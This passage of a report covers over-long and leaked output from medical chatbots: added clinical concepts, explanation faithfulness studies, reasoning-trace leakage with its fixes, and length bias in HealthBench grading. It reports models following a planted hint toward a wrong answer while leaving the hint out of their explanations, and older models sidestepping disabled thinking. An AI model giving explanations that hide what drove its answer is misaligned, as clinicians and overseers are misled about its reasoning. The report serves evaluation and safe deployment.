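The efficiency scale can penalize short off-scope tangents too lightly, because they hardly obscure the rest of the answer. The ultrasound sentence in the earlier cystitis answer might lower the score by only a point or so, although it was the addition most likely to cause an unnecessary test. The rubric has another scale for the choice of tests, but raters mark it "not applicable" when the question calls for no decision about testing, so an unrequested ultrasound could receive little or no penalty. A team that adopts the rubric should add its own criterion for tests and referrals that nobody asked about.

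Jiang and colleagues designed the rubric mainly for reasoning over patients' hospital records. Nobody has yet tested whether raters using it agree with one another or whether it helps clinically, so for now it is more useful for providing a shared vocabulary than for producing scores.

### Counting what models add

Researchers can also count the surplus instead of judging it. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, on 50 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation site. They asked each model each question three times through the ChatGPT website and three times through the API, the interface developers use to build their own products. They also tried GPT-5.3 in ChatGPT Health, a version of the website for health questions, which accepted 42 of the 50. They collected 726 answers in all.

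GPT-5.4 itself listed the clinical concepts in each answer, using prompts that clinicians had reviewed. A concept was a condition, test, treatment or referral to a specialist. The researchers then counted the concepts that the patient had not raised in the question.

| Model and access | Average words | Added clinical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, API | 268 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | 377 | 6.7 |
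| GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | 373 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, API | 425 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, ChatGPT | 451 | 6.7 |

On average, an answer introduced six or seven conditions, tests, treatments or referrals that the patient had not mentioned. Length was a poor predictor of this number. GPT-5.3's answers on the ChatGPT website were about 40% longer than its answers from the API, but on average they introduced less than one more concept.

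The count does not show whether the additions were warranted, and the researchers did not try to judge this. Somebody who asks what could be causing their tiredness wants to hear about conditions they haven't named. In the apixaban example, paracetamol and serious bleeding would count as additions, just as a scan and a physiotherapy referral would. An answer that gave only the ibuprofen dose would add nothing and so get the lowest count, although it would be the most dangerous. To judge whether an addition is needed, someone has to compare it with a list of what that question requires.

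When the same model answered the same question twice in the same setting, only about 59% to 66% of the concepts added by either answer appeared in both. This suggests that some additions were not essential, because two answers should agree more closely on essential content. Some of the variation may come from equally good alternatives, such as two suitable painkillers, but the additions that appear in only one run would be worth checking first.

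Pu and colleagues' other counts suggest that models tend to cover the branches and ask a question as well. GPT-5.3 on the ChatGPT website asked for more information in 76% of its answers, but its answers averaged 377 words, so the question usually came with a long reply. On a range from self-care to calling 911, answers named an average of about three levels of care for GPT-5.3 and four for GPT-5.4. Naming several levels can be good advice if the answer links each one to clear symptoms. Otherwise, the patient still has to decide where to go.

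### Complete lists in the wrong order

*Asking the Right Questions* (McCoy, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify which information matters most. It used 145 templates from Stanford's electronic consultation service, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient. Each template lists the information the specialist needs for a particular condition, such as symptoms, medicines and test results. The specialists who wrote the templates were instructed to balance the value of each item against the work it would create.

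The researchers used 20 templates to tune the models' instructions, penalizing both missing items and excess length. For each of the remaining 125 conditions, they then gave each of six models the condition's name and specialty and asked for a template. OpenAI's o3 covered 92.2% of the specialists' items, but its lists were 2.58 times as long as theirs. Claude 4 Sonnet covered 82.0% with lists about twice as long as the specialists'. Llama 3 70B wrote the shortest lists, 1.27 times as long as the specialists', and covered 71.2%.

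A model then ranked the items in each list by importance, and the researchers cut the list to the length of the specialists' template. Coverage by o3 fell to 60.4%, and to 36% in psychiatry. Kimi K2, which had covered 78.2% at full length, now covered 69.5%, more than o3. Without a length limit, o3 would have ranked first, but it was not the best choice for a reader with limited time.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may rank better. They also wrote freely and cut afterwards, which may be harder than writing to a known limit. The templates reflect the views of a few specialists at one institution, so an item missing from a template may still have been useful.

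The doctors who reviewed some of the models' work also had trouble prioritising. For 20 new topics, they judged 361 of o3's 494 items necessary, or about 18 per template, while the specialists' own templates averaged eight. McCoy and colleagues conclude that both models and expert reviewers favour completeness when nothing forces them to be brief. A team that shows a doctor a draft and asks whether each sentence is useful should expect her to say yes to many of them. It will learn more by asking which three points she would keep if only three would fit.

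### Whether to show the reasoning

The hardest question is whether an answer should include reasons. A clinician who has to answer for a decision may want to know why the model recommends one drug over another, so that she can check whether the argument applies to her patient. Accountability and informed consent are also ethical grounds for explanation. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges these motives but argues that developers should discourage people from asking models for reasons, because stated reasons make a system look like a competent thinker and encourage readers to defer to it.

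A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the real process. Afolabi and colleagues tested the faithfulness of three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. Each model gave its answer in up to five steps and quoted the passage of the question that supported each step. The team then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Removing the passage changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

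*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports a similar test of six other models on 150 exam questions. Removing a clinical concept that the model had cited changed its answer in 23.3% of cases. A typical pair of models gave the same answer to about 81% of questions, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%.

These figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are. A case may contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could still reach it when one was missing. This may also explain why, in Bolla and colleagues' study, removing a concept changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), since a model that is unsure of its answer is more easily swayed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) adds that Afolabi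 and colleagues' study was small and covered only multiple-choice questions, so it provides little evidence about ordinary written answers.

In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. A reader would have seen a medical argument for an answer that, in many cases, the model had chosen because of the hint. The hints were artificially blunt, but a clinician who writes "I think this is gout" may influence the model in a similar way.

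An explanation can therefore be a poor record of how the model reached its answer and still be a sound argument. A short rationale, unlike a raw trace, is a sentence or clause written for the reader that gives a reason they can check without trusting the model. In the apixaban answer, the rationale is "because together they make serious bleeding more likely". A pharmacist could confirm this in a minute, and it would be true even if the model had chosen its advice for some other reason.

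An unedited reasoning trace takes much longer to read, and a clinician who read it would still not know which parts had affected the answer. Developers may have good uses for it, but it does not belong in an answer about a patient, whether it appears there by choice or by accident.

The models in both experiments wrote their explanations on request, as part of the answer, so a short rationale is not necessarily more faithful than a trace. But the reader can check the rationale against a guideline or the patient's record, so it should name the fact it depends on, such as a kidney result or a drug interaction, and not describe what the model "considered".

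This does not fully answer a further objection from Lack and colleagues, who cite evidence that explanations make clinicians give more weight to a system's advice without necessarily making them better at spotting wrong advice. In one experiment they describe, an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on skin conditions, advice with explanations misled laypeople more easily than it did experienced physicians.

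The value of giving a reason also depends on the reader. A specialist can often test a reason on the spot, so a clause of rationale is usually worth including. A patient is less able to test it and may be persuaded anyway, so a reason for a patient should mainly help them follow the advice safely, as the bleeding warning does. A good reason in the answer can't replace evidence about how often the system is right for either reader. Lack and colleagues compare this with prescribing, where doctors rely on drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown what the drugs do.

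## How reasoning text reaches the reader and how to stop it

Few teams intend to show readers a reasoning trace. When one appears in an answer, the fault may lie in the model, the software that runs it, or the application that displays the result. These faults look much the same to the reader but need different fixes. Nearly all the evidence on how this happens comes from outside medicine: developers' bug reports, software manuals, a privacy experiment and an image-based test.

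### One text, divided by markers

The trace and the answer are one run of text, so software can tell them apart only by the markers. Ronacher (2026) explains in *What Is Reasoning* that these markers are special tokens (tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write). Developers train the model to produce the markers in the right places.

Many open models, including DeepSeek's, put the trace between a pair of think tags and the answer after the closing tag. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are also open, use a format called Harmony, which labels each of the model's messages with a channel. The analysis channel holds the trace and the final channel holds the answer. A third channel, commentary, mostly carries tool calls, which are requests to other software such as a search engine. It can also hold a preamble, a short note telling the user what the model is about to do. In its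 guide to the format, available in Chinese as *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, OpenAI warns developers not to show users the analysis channel, because its text does not meet the final channel's safety standards.

A program called a parser uses the markers to separate the trace from the answer. In vLLM, software for running open models, the parser puts each in its own field, so the application only has to display the answer field. vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* lists parsers by model family.

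This works if the model puts its reasoning on the correct side of the marker and the parser recognises the marker. Ronacher describes correct placement as a learned convention, so a model can break it. If the model writes reasoning in the final channel, the parser includes it in the answer.

| How reasoning escapes | What the reader may see | First repair to try |
|---|---|---|
| The closing marker is missing or malformed | Pages of working, or no answer at all | Allow more tokens and reject unfinished output |
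| The software parses the wrong format | Working or raw markers in nearly every answer | Select the parser made for the model |
| The application treats text between tool calls as part of the answer | A running commentary before the answer | Display only messages labelled as final |
| The model closes its trace, then starts reasoning again | A finished answer followed by second thoughts | Detect the fault and generate a new answer |
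| A non-thinking mode deliberates in the answer | "Wait" and changes of mind throughout | Turn thinking on, or change the model |

### Missing and misread markers

Developers usually cap the number of tokens in a response, and the reasoning trace counts towards the cap. If the model reaches the cap before finishing the trace, the trace has no closing marker. A parser that treats text as the answer until it finds a complete trace will then display pages of working, while one that treats the text as the trace will display nothing. OpenAI's API marks such responses as incomplete, and an application should check for that status before it displays anything. OpenAI also suggests that teams starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer.

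*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a model adapted from Google's Gemma 4 on 434 descriptions of maternal and child health cases, with a cap of 3,000 tokens. One version returned no usable diagnosis in 94 cases and the other in 93, about one in five, and none of these outputs had closed its reasoning trace. The researchers stored the traces separately and no reader saw them, so these figures are not leak rates. However, a parser that failed to remove unclosed traces could have shown a patient up to 3,000 tokens of unfinished reasoning in each of these cases.

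A somewhat higher token cap would probably have produced few additional answers. In one version, 102 cases still had no answer at 2,000 tokens, and only eight of those had one by 3,000. Many of the failed traces repeatedly settled on the same diagnosis.

The researchers fixed this by closing the trace for the model and asking for the diagnosis in a fixed format, which produced an answer every time. The answer was usually a diagnosis the model had already stated in its trace. But one forced answer shortened "postpartum hemorrhage due to coagulopathy" to "postpartum hemorrhage", omitting the clotting disorder, and the grader rejected it. Another replaced juvenile arthritis with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, and the grader accepted the change. A team that forces answers this way should check them as carefully as any others.

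If reasoning appears in nearly every answer, the parser is the first thing to check. *Reasoning Parser*, a manual page for LightLLM, another program that runs models, lists "Reasoning content not separated" among its common issues. It recommends checking which parser the operator chose, whether separation is on, and what options were passed to the chat template, which turns a conversation into the marked-up text a model reads.

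The template can also cause leaks. Some software switches thinking on by writing the opening tag itself, so the model's output contains only the closing tag. A clean-up rule that searches for a matching pair of tags then removes nothing.

Even the right parser can have bugs. In January 2026, a contributor to vLLM submitted a fix for its Harmony parser, which had been hiding preambles meant for users and letting the text of tool calls into visible content (thepushkarp, 2026). After updating its serving software, a team should therefore test for missing text as well as leaks.

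It is often unclear whether the model or the software causes a leak. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, developers using the LangChain library reported raw Harmony markers in their output. One of them insisted that the model was at fault and proposed testing this with a different library. A more direct check is to log the model's output before it reaches the parser. If the markers in the log are missing or misplaced, the model is at fault; otherwise, the software is. These logs need the same protection as the patient's record, because the reasoning in them may repeat parts of it.

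### Text between tool calls

OpenAI's recent reasoning models can write visible text before and between steps of reasoning, for example when a clinical assistant looks up a patient's blood results and then searches a guideline before answering. Some of this text is deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends asking for a short preamble on long tasks so that users can see that work has begun. The text becomes a problem when an application joins every visible message and presents the result as the answer.

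This may be what happened in *GPT-5 sometimes returns intermediate reasoning steps in final `output_text` blocks*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In rare cases, a developer's customer-service answers began with reasoning text that included a check of an account, a question about how to handle that type of account, and a reminder to follow the instructions, followed by the proper answer. The developer's code joined the text of all the assistant's messages, and the developer found nothing in the output that distinguished the final one.

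The developer in the thread enabled encrypted reasoning items, stopped seeing the fault, and marked it as solved. Another user reported the same result. These items are encrypted copies of the trace that the application cannot read but can send back with its next request, so that the model still has its earlier reasoning when OpenAI stores nothing between requests. Nobody in the thread established why this helped. A model without its earlier reasoning may write it out again in the visible answer. The fault was also rare and the developer had never managed to reproduce it, so its disappearance is weaker evidence than a controlled test. OpenAI now returns the encrypted items by default when it does not store the conversation, but the application still has to send them back.

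OpenAI has since added the label that the developer was missing, a "phase" field that marks each assistant message from recent models as either commentary or the final answer. An application can show commentary as a temporary status line, or hide it, and keep only the final answer. If the application itself sends earlier messages back to the model, it should leave their labels unchanged. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, the older Chat Completions format cannot carry these labels, so a team that needs them has to use the newer Responses API.

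Two similar reports have no recorded fix. In *(GPT 5.1) Reasoning tokens in final output on Azure OpenAI*, a developer using GPT-5.1 through Microsoft's cloud found what looked like reasoning, in a mixture of Danish and English, at the start of an answer. The text matched the model's tool calls, and the system prompt contained no instruction to write preambles. The developer could not reproduce the fault, and the only reply was a recommendation to contact Microsoft.

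The other report, *GPT-OSS-120B*, concerns an open model running on the cloud service Groq. The developer had set reasoning to "hidden" but saw stray text such as "First…" in four out of ten requests. Someone who replied tried the same settings and could not reproduce this. Other users described related problems. Some linked them to long conversations or to having several tools, although one saw the fault with a single tool. The main advice was to break large tasks into smaller ones. These reports show that the fault occurs with several models and services, but they can't show how often, because developers whose systems work properly have no reason to post.

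### Reasoning that starts again

Reasoning can also reach the reader when every marker is in place, if the model closes its trace, answers, and then starts thinking again. Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Leaky Thoughts*, an early study of privacy in reasoning models. They wrote 20 fictional user profiles, each with 26 items such as name, age and health conditions, and paired each item with eight situations, including restaurant and medical bookings. In each of the 4,160 resulting cases, a model had to decide whether to share the item. They instructed the model to think only between the think tags and to use placeholders there for personal details.

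In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for the user's age while booking a restaurant table. In its reasoning trace, the model used a placeholder, as instructed, and concluded that the restaurant did not need the information. Its answer began correctly with "I refuse to answer". The model then wrote "Okay, let me try to work through this step by step", stated that the user was 41, concluded that it should not reveal this, and refused again.

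The researchers counted such cases by searching the answers for phrases that often open a reasoning trace, such as "Okay," and "I need to". The reasoning models leaked reasoning text in 5.55% of answers on average. The rate was 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and highest for s1, at 26.4%. The researchers counted outputs with no closing tag separately, so missing tags do not explain these figures.

A phrase search would flag an answer that opened with a harmless "Okay," and miss a leak that was worded differently. All the models were open ones from 2025 or earlier, so current systems may do much better or have different faults. The study is now most useful as proof that a model can resume its reasoning after a correct answer, which a parser cannot detect.

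It also matters for any clinical system that puts health records in the prompt, because traces tend to repeat what the prompt contains. Most of the models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of traces, and 19% to 78% of traces, depending on the model, contained at least one real personal detail. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same repetition in newer models from four families. In 3% to 49% of replies, protected records about other people appeared in the trace but not in the answer, and an instruction to keep personal data out of the reasoning did not significantly reduce this.

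Suppose a father uses a family account to ask a hospital's chatbot about his teenage daughter's acne treatment. Some acne drugs can harm a fetus, so a careful model might note in its reasoning the contraceptive listed in her record. The answer would not need to mention it, but leaked reasoning would reveal it to her father. The surest protection is to give the model only the parts of the record that the question requires.

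As another protection, Green and colleagues replaced personal details in the finished trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. On average, this raised the privacy score by about 3 percentage points, but the models also shared about 8 points less of the information they were supposed to share. A clinical answer could lose a relevant allergy or kidney result in the same way.

### Non-thinking modes that think

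Some teams turn thinking off to get faster or cheaper answers. This removes the separate trace, but the model may still reason in the answer. Ronacher explains that thinking can be disabled by writing the closing tag at the start of the model's response, as if it had already finished thinking. He has seen older models get around this by writing their reasoning into computer commands whose output was discarded. Green and colleagues also found that models sometimes kept reasoning after the researchers had closed the trace.

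*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) compared Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode with an older Qwen model of similar size that has no thinking mode. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3's answers averaged 4,062 tokens and the older model's 1,729. Qwen3's answers also contained 646 uses of "wait". Some written working is reasonable in mathematics, so the extra length is not a fault in itself, but readers have little use for hesitations like "wait".

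*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) points out that thinking and non-thinking modes are hard to keep apart because they share one network and may differ by only a few tokens in the prompt. It found that further training in non-thinking mode can make the model think more readily in that mode. According to a review in *Thinking Leakage* (2026), some researchers have limited the length of non-thinking answers to suppress this thinking. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) instead gives each mode some components of its own, which made non-thinking answers shorter and reduced the leakage. A team that only deploys a model can't make such a change, but it can choose a different mode or model.

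### PatternEval and the gap between modes

The most detailed leak rates come from PatternEval, a benchmark presented in *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It contains 2,415 prompts, each combining an image with text. Of these, 1,181 test what a model sees in a picture and where, 579 involve reading text or charts, and 655 require knowledge or reasoning. The researchers ran 25 model configurations on every prompt, once with thinking and once without, and judged only the text meant for the user.

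The study defined leakage as traces of an internal process, draft analysis, self-correction or explicit thinking markers in the final answer. A concise, polished explanation did not count. Another model judged the answers, and its judgments of leakage agreed well with human labels. It also checked for needless repetition, contradictions, and analysis that only appears to support its conclusion.

| Model | Leakage, non-thinking | Leakage, thinking | Any of the four faults, non-thinking | Any of the four faults, thinking |
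|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.4% | 0.1% | 49.6% | 1.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 42.1% | 3.6% | 44.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 32.2% | 13.5% | 75.9% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 1.5% | 33.2% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.3% | 4.0% | 26.8% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.9% | 1.9% | 22.1% | 3.6% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 8.9% | 1.7% | 11.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

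All 25 configurations leaked reasoning more often in non-thinking mode, where the leak rate averaged about 22%, compared with 3% in thinking mode. The widest gap between modes for any of the four faults was 48.64 percentage points, for Kimi-K2.6, and was mostly due to leakage. The gap exceeded 20 points in 17 of the 25 configurations.

Larger models did not necessarily leak less reasoning when thinking was turned off. In the Qwen3.5 series, the largest model leaked reasoning in 25.7% of its non-thinking answers, compared with 28.2% for a model about a hundredth of its size. Model family mattered far more. GPT-5.5 almost never leaked reasoning in either mode, although turning thinking off cut its accuracy from 75% to 59%.

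Fault rates also varied widely by type of task. With thinking turned off, Kimi-K2.6 showed at least one of the four faults in 88% of its answers to general reasoning questions but only 3% of its answers on image-recognition tasks. If clinical questions follow the same pattern, a chatbot could answer questions about opening hours or standard doses cleanly but still leak reasoning when it has to weigh up a difficult case, and a small test of easy questions would miss the problem.

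Wang and colleagues describe PatternEval, which is not medical, as a stress test that does not measure how common the faults are in deployment. They began with prompts that had already produced faults, paid particular attention to difficult non-thinking answers, and then favoured categories in which answers varied. The emphasis on non-thinking failures may have widened the gap between thinking and non-thinking modes.

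The definition of leakage is also broad. Under its instructions, the judge counts phrases such as "let us analyze step by step" as leakage even if a tidy explanation follows. The percentages therefore include both openings that a clinician might find only slightly wordy and leaked changes of dose that could mislead her.

Even so, the choice of prompts alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large and consistent, so teams have good reason to test the exact mode they plan to use. Wang and colleagues also reduced the faults through additional training with a method called PatternRL. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that some newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, cannot run with reasoning off, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can.

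No study appears to have published a leak rate for clinical questions. The closest clinical figure, for unfinished traces in *MamaReason*, measures missing answers rather than leaked reasoning. The same study gives a clinical reason for caution about turning thinking off. It arranged its cases in 217 pairs and counted how often a model got both cases right. One version got both right in 116 pairs with thinking off, and in 138 with thinking on and answers forced where necessary. The two conditions had different token limits, so thinking may not explain the whole difference.

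### Why deleting the tags is not enough

Deleting the think tags and everything between them removes a complete trace that the parser missed. It can't remove reasoning that the model wrote as ordinary prose, either after the closing tag or in non-thinking mode, because no tag marks where that reasoning starts or ends. Deleting only the tags makes matters worse, because it removes the only marker of where the answer begins.

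Searching for words typical of leaked reasoning is risky in medicine because clinical advice often contains "should" and "must" too, often in safety instructions. One developer in the GPT-5 thread posted a rule meant to fix every case. If the text contains a word such as "hmm", "should" or "must", the rule usually keeps only what comes before it. Applied to the invented sentence "You can take paracetamol, but you must not take ibuprofen with apixaban", it returns "You can take paracetamol, but you". If the answer contains a phrase in quotation marks, the rule may return only that phrase.

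A word search can still help flag answers for closer inspection, as long as it doesn't edit the text. "The user said" is a more specific sign of leaked reasoning than "wait" because it is rarely part of advice to a patient, while "wait" appears in normal instructions such as "wait six hours before the next dose".

### Parsing, retrying, rewriting and withholding

The first fix should be to have the application read the answer from its own field. This takes little work, adds no noticeable delay and cannot change the wording of the advice. It fixes every case in which the model labelled its text correctly but the application ignored the labels. It does not help when the model puts its reasoning in the answer field, so the team also needs a second safeguard.

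The simplest fix is to discard the answer and generate another. One retry would cut a leak rate of 5.55% to about 0.3% if leaks were random and the system detected every one, but they cluster on particular questions and settings. A non-thinking mode that reasons in its answer to a hard case will probably do so again, so the retry should change something, for example by turning thinking on. A reply in the Groq thread also suggested adding a timestamp to the prompt, because the service might repeat faulty text from its cache if it received an identical one.

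A retry produces a new answer, which may recommend different tests or leave out a warning from the first. Pu and colleagues repeated their questions and showed how much a model's additions can vary between attempts. The system therefore has to check the second answer for content as well as for leaks.

Another developer in the GPT-5 thread had noticed that the reasoning field was empty whenever the leak occurred, and was considering retrying automatically in those cases. An empty field can help detect leaks, because a model that writes its reasoning in the answer may leave the trace empty. But a model may also skip the trace when a question is easy, so an empty field doesn't prove that a leak occurred.

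Rewriting means asking a model to remove the working notes and keep the advice. Unlike tag deletion, this can remove reasoning written in ordinary prose. But the model may alter a dose, drop a condition or keep the wrong one of two conflicting statements. If a leaked passage reads "5 days or 7? No, 5", the model has to recognize that 5 is the final answer. It could also lose a detail such as the clotting disorder that the forced answer in *MamaReason* left out. Rewriting is easier to justify if software can compare the drugs, numbers and warnings in the two versions and reject any unexplained change.

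Withholding the answer is the last resort. It prevents the leak completely but also removes all the useful content, and in an emergency that loss could do more harm than the leak. The application should never leave the user with a blank screen. In a clinical service, it should tell the user that no answer is available, how to reach a professional and when to seek emergency help. OpenAI describes a similar practice for a different kind of check, noting that its products may hold a response for an additional automated safety check and not show it if it fails.

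A sensible order for most clinical systems is to parse by field, inspect the result, retry once with a changed setting, and withhold the answer if the second attempt also fails. Rewriting fits best where a clinician will review the text before a patient sees it.

### Text that is already on the screen

Retrying, rewriting and withholding work only if the system can inspect an answer before the user reads it. Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying each piece of text as the model produces it. By the time a detector finds a leak, the user may have seen a discarded diagnosis or someone else's personal details. The application can erase the text from the screen, but the user may remember it or have copied it, or a screen reader may have already read it aloud.

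An application can stream a response and still separate the reasoning from the answer by field. *Responses API streaming*, a guide on OpenAI's forum, explains that reasoning text from gpt-oss models arrives as a separate type of event, which applications usually store without showing. In vLLM, each streamed piece has one field for reasoning and another for the answer, according to *How to get thinking content in qwen3.5 thinking*. An application that displays only the answer field can start showing the answer as soon as the reasoning ends. Streaming does not keep readers from seeing reasoning that the model has put in the answer field.

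Holding back the first sentence or two would catch an answer that opens with working notes, such as the one in the GPT-5 thread, but would miss the DeepSeek-R1 example, where the leak followed a correct refusal. To catch that leak, the application has to check each sentence before releasing it or hold the whole answer until the model has finished. Checking sentence by sentence shortens the wait, but a sentence may look harmless until the next one contradicts it.

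Holding the whole text is usually better for clinical answers. A well-scoped answer is short, so the reader gains little from watching it appear, and the application can show a status line such as "Checking the guideline" during the wait. Delaying a longer answer is harder to justify, particularly if the user may need urgent advice. In that case, the application could check and release a brief safety instruction first and hold the explanation.

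If a leak gets through, the application should also remove it from the stored conversation. Harmony models are meant to work without old analysis messages once they have given a final answer, so vLLM deletes those messages from longer conversations. It can't remove reasoning that leaked into the final channel. If that text stays there, the model will receive it in the next request as part of a normal answer and may imitate it.

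## How graders score length and stray content

Few teams have enough clinicians to read all of their chatbot's answers after changing its prompt or model, so many developers rely on a rubric score to tell whether the answers have improved. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the main sources of rubrics for free-text medical answers. Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench even when they are no better.

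HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Physicians wrote a separate list of criteria for every conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 conversations that are difficult even for leading models. HealthBench Professional is a separate set of 525 conversations, which physicians wrote while trying out an assistant for clinicians. In about a third of those, the physician was trying to make the model fail.

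Another language model grades each conversation by marking which criteria are met. The conversation's score is the sum of the points for those criteria, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

### What an extra sentence earns

Suppose, for example, that a physician had written this rubric for the clinician's cystitis question from the start of this report (the rubric and the answers are invented).

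| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable first-line antibiotic | +8 |
| Gives the correct dose and duration | +7 |
| Says what to do if symptoms persist or get worse | +3 |
| Mentions common side effects | +2 |
| Recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | −8 |

The positive points add up to 20, so each point is worth 5 on the 100-point scale.

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
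| The one-sentence answer | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| The same, plus a sentence on persistent symptoms and one on side effects | 20 of 20 | 100 |
| The bad answer, with its leaked reasoning, ultrasound and repeated conclusion | 15 of 20 | 75 |
| The bad answer, if the rubric also had "Advises imaging without a reason (−5)" | 10 of 20 | 50 |

The one-sentence answer contains everything the clinician asked for and scores 75. Two more sentences raise the score to 100. She might welcome them, but a model can gain the points without judging whether she would. If it includes enough material, some of it will match criteria the model was not given.

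The bad answer also scores 75, because its three extra sentences match no criterion. The ultrasound lowers the score only if the physician who wrote the rubric thought to include a criterion against it, and most people writing a rubric for a dosing question would not.

The mix of criteria adds to the incentive to write long answers. About 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness, and only about 8% concern communication quality, the category in which an unwieldy answer would be most likely to lose points. KMed-31B, for example, is a medical model that the Korean company NAVER built from Google's Gemma 4. With thinking turned off, it scored 41.87 overall on HealthBench Hard, against 22.95 for the original Gemma model, even though its score for communication quality was about three points lower. Its score for completeness was 45.79, against Gemma's 21.41.

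Some rubrics even give points for content that the prompt did not request. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language benchmark. In its hardest part, the prompt asked only for an interpretation of real laboratory reports, but some criteria also required the answer to state the relevant medical rule and name a source for it, usually a Chinese guideline. Models earned an average of 16.5% of those points, and could lose them even with the right conclusion about the patient. Zhao and colleagues defend the requirement because a named source lets a clinician check the advice. That is reasonable, but a model that learned from such a rubric would start citing guidelines to people who hadn't asked for them.

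### The length adjustment

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria, and a developer could use length to raise scores without making a model any more useful or safe. The company therefore reports scores adjusted for the length of the final answer. An answer of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a fixed rate:

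adjusted score = raw score − rate × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

The rate is the number of points per 500 characters, and it differs between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Rate | Astra's raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 34.2 | 1,697 | 36.6 |

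On HealthBench Professional, Astra's answers averaged 1,185 characters over the reference length, or 2.37 blocks of 500. At 1.47 points per block, the penalty was 3.5 points, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On HealthBench, its answers averaged 240 characters under the reference length, or 0.48 of a block. At 2.99 points per block, it gained 1.4 points and rose from 56.9 to 58.3. OpenAI published these corrected figures on 22 September after finding a misconfiguration in its first tests. The formula is linear, so applying it to the average length gives the same result as adjusting every answer and then averaging.

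Only the final answer counts towards the length, so reasoning adds to the count only if it leaks into the answer. OpenAI does not tell the models about the length penalty in their prompts.

For a single answer, the length adjustment is too small to reflect the most important faults. The good cystitis answer has 105 characters and the bad one has 450. Both gain points for brevity because they are well under 2,000 characters. At the HealthBench Professional rate, the good answer gains 5.6 points and the bad one gains 4.6, so the leak, the ultrasound and the repeated conclusion together reduce the bonus by only one point.

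The penalty also leaves an incentive to add content. At that rate, a 100-character sentence lowers the score by about 0.3 points, but it earns 15 if it matches the criterion about persistent symptoms. A model would gain on average from adding any harmless sentence with more than a 2% chance of matching that criterion, or about 5% at the HealthBench Hard rate. Most real rubrics have more criteria than this one, so each match is usually worth less, but adding a plausible sentence will often still raise the expected score.

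### How rankings move

The adjustment matters more when one model usually writes longer answers than another. It changes the ranking of OpenAI's models on HealthBench. Terra, Sol and Luna in the table are three versions of GPT-5.6, the generation before Astra.

| Model | Raw score | Average length | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
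| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |

By raw score, the newest and most capable model comes third, behind GPT-5.5. After adjustment it comes first, and GPT-5.5 falls to fourth. On HealthBench Hard, Terra and Astra score almost the same before adjustment (34.3 and 34.2), but Astra leads by nearly four points afterwards (36.6 to 32.7). On HealthBench Professional, adjustment doesn't change the order of the five models. OpenAI considers that test the most informative of the set, partly because improvements on it have better predicted improvements on the company's private tests.

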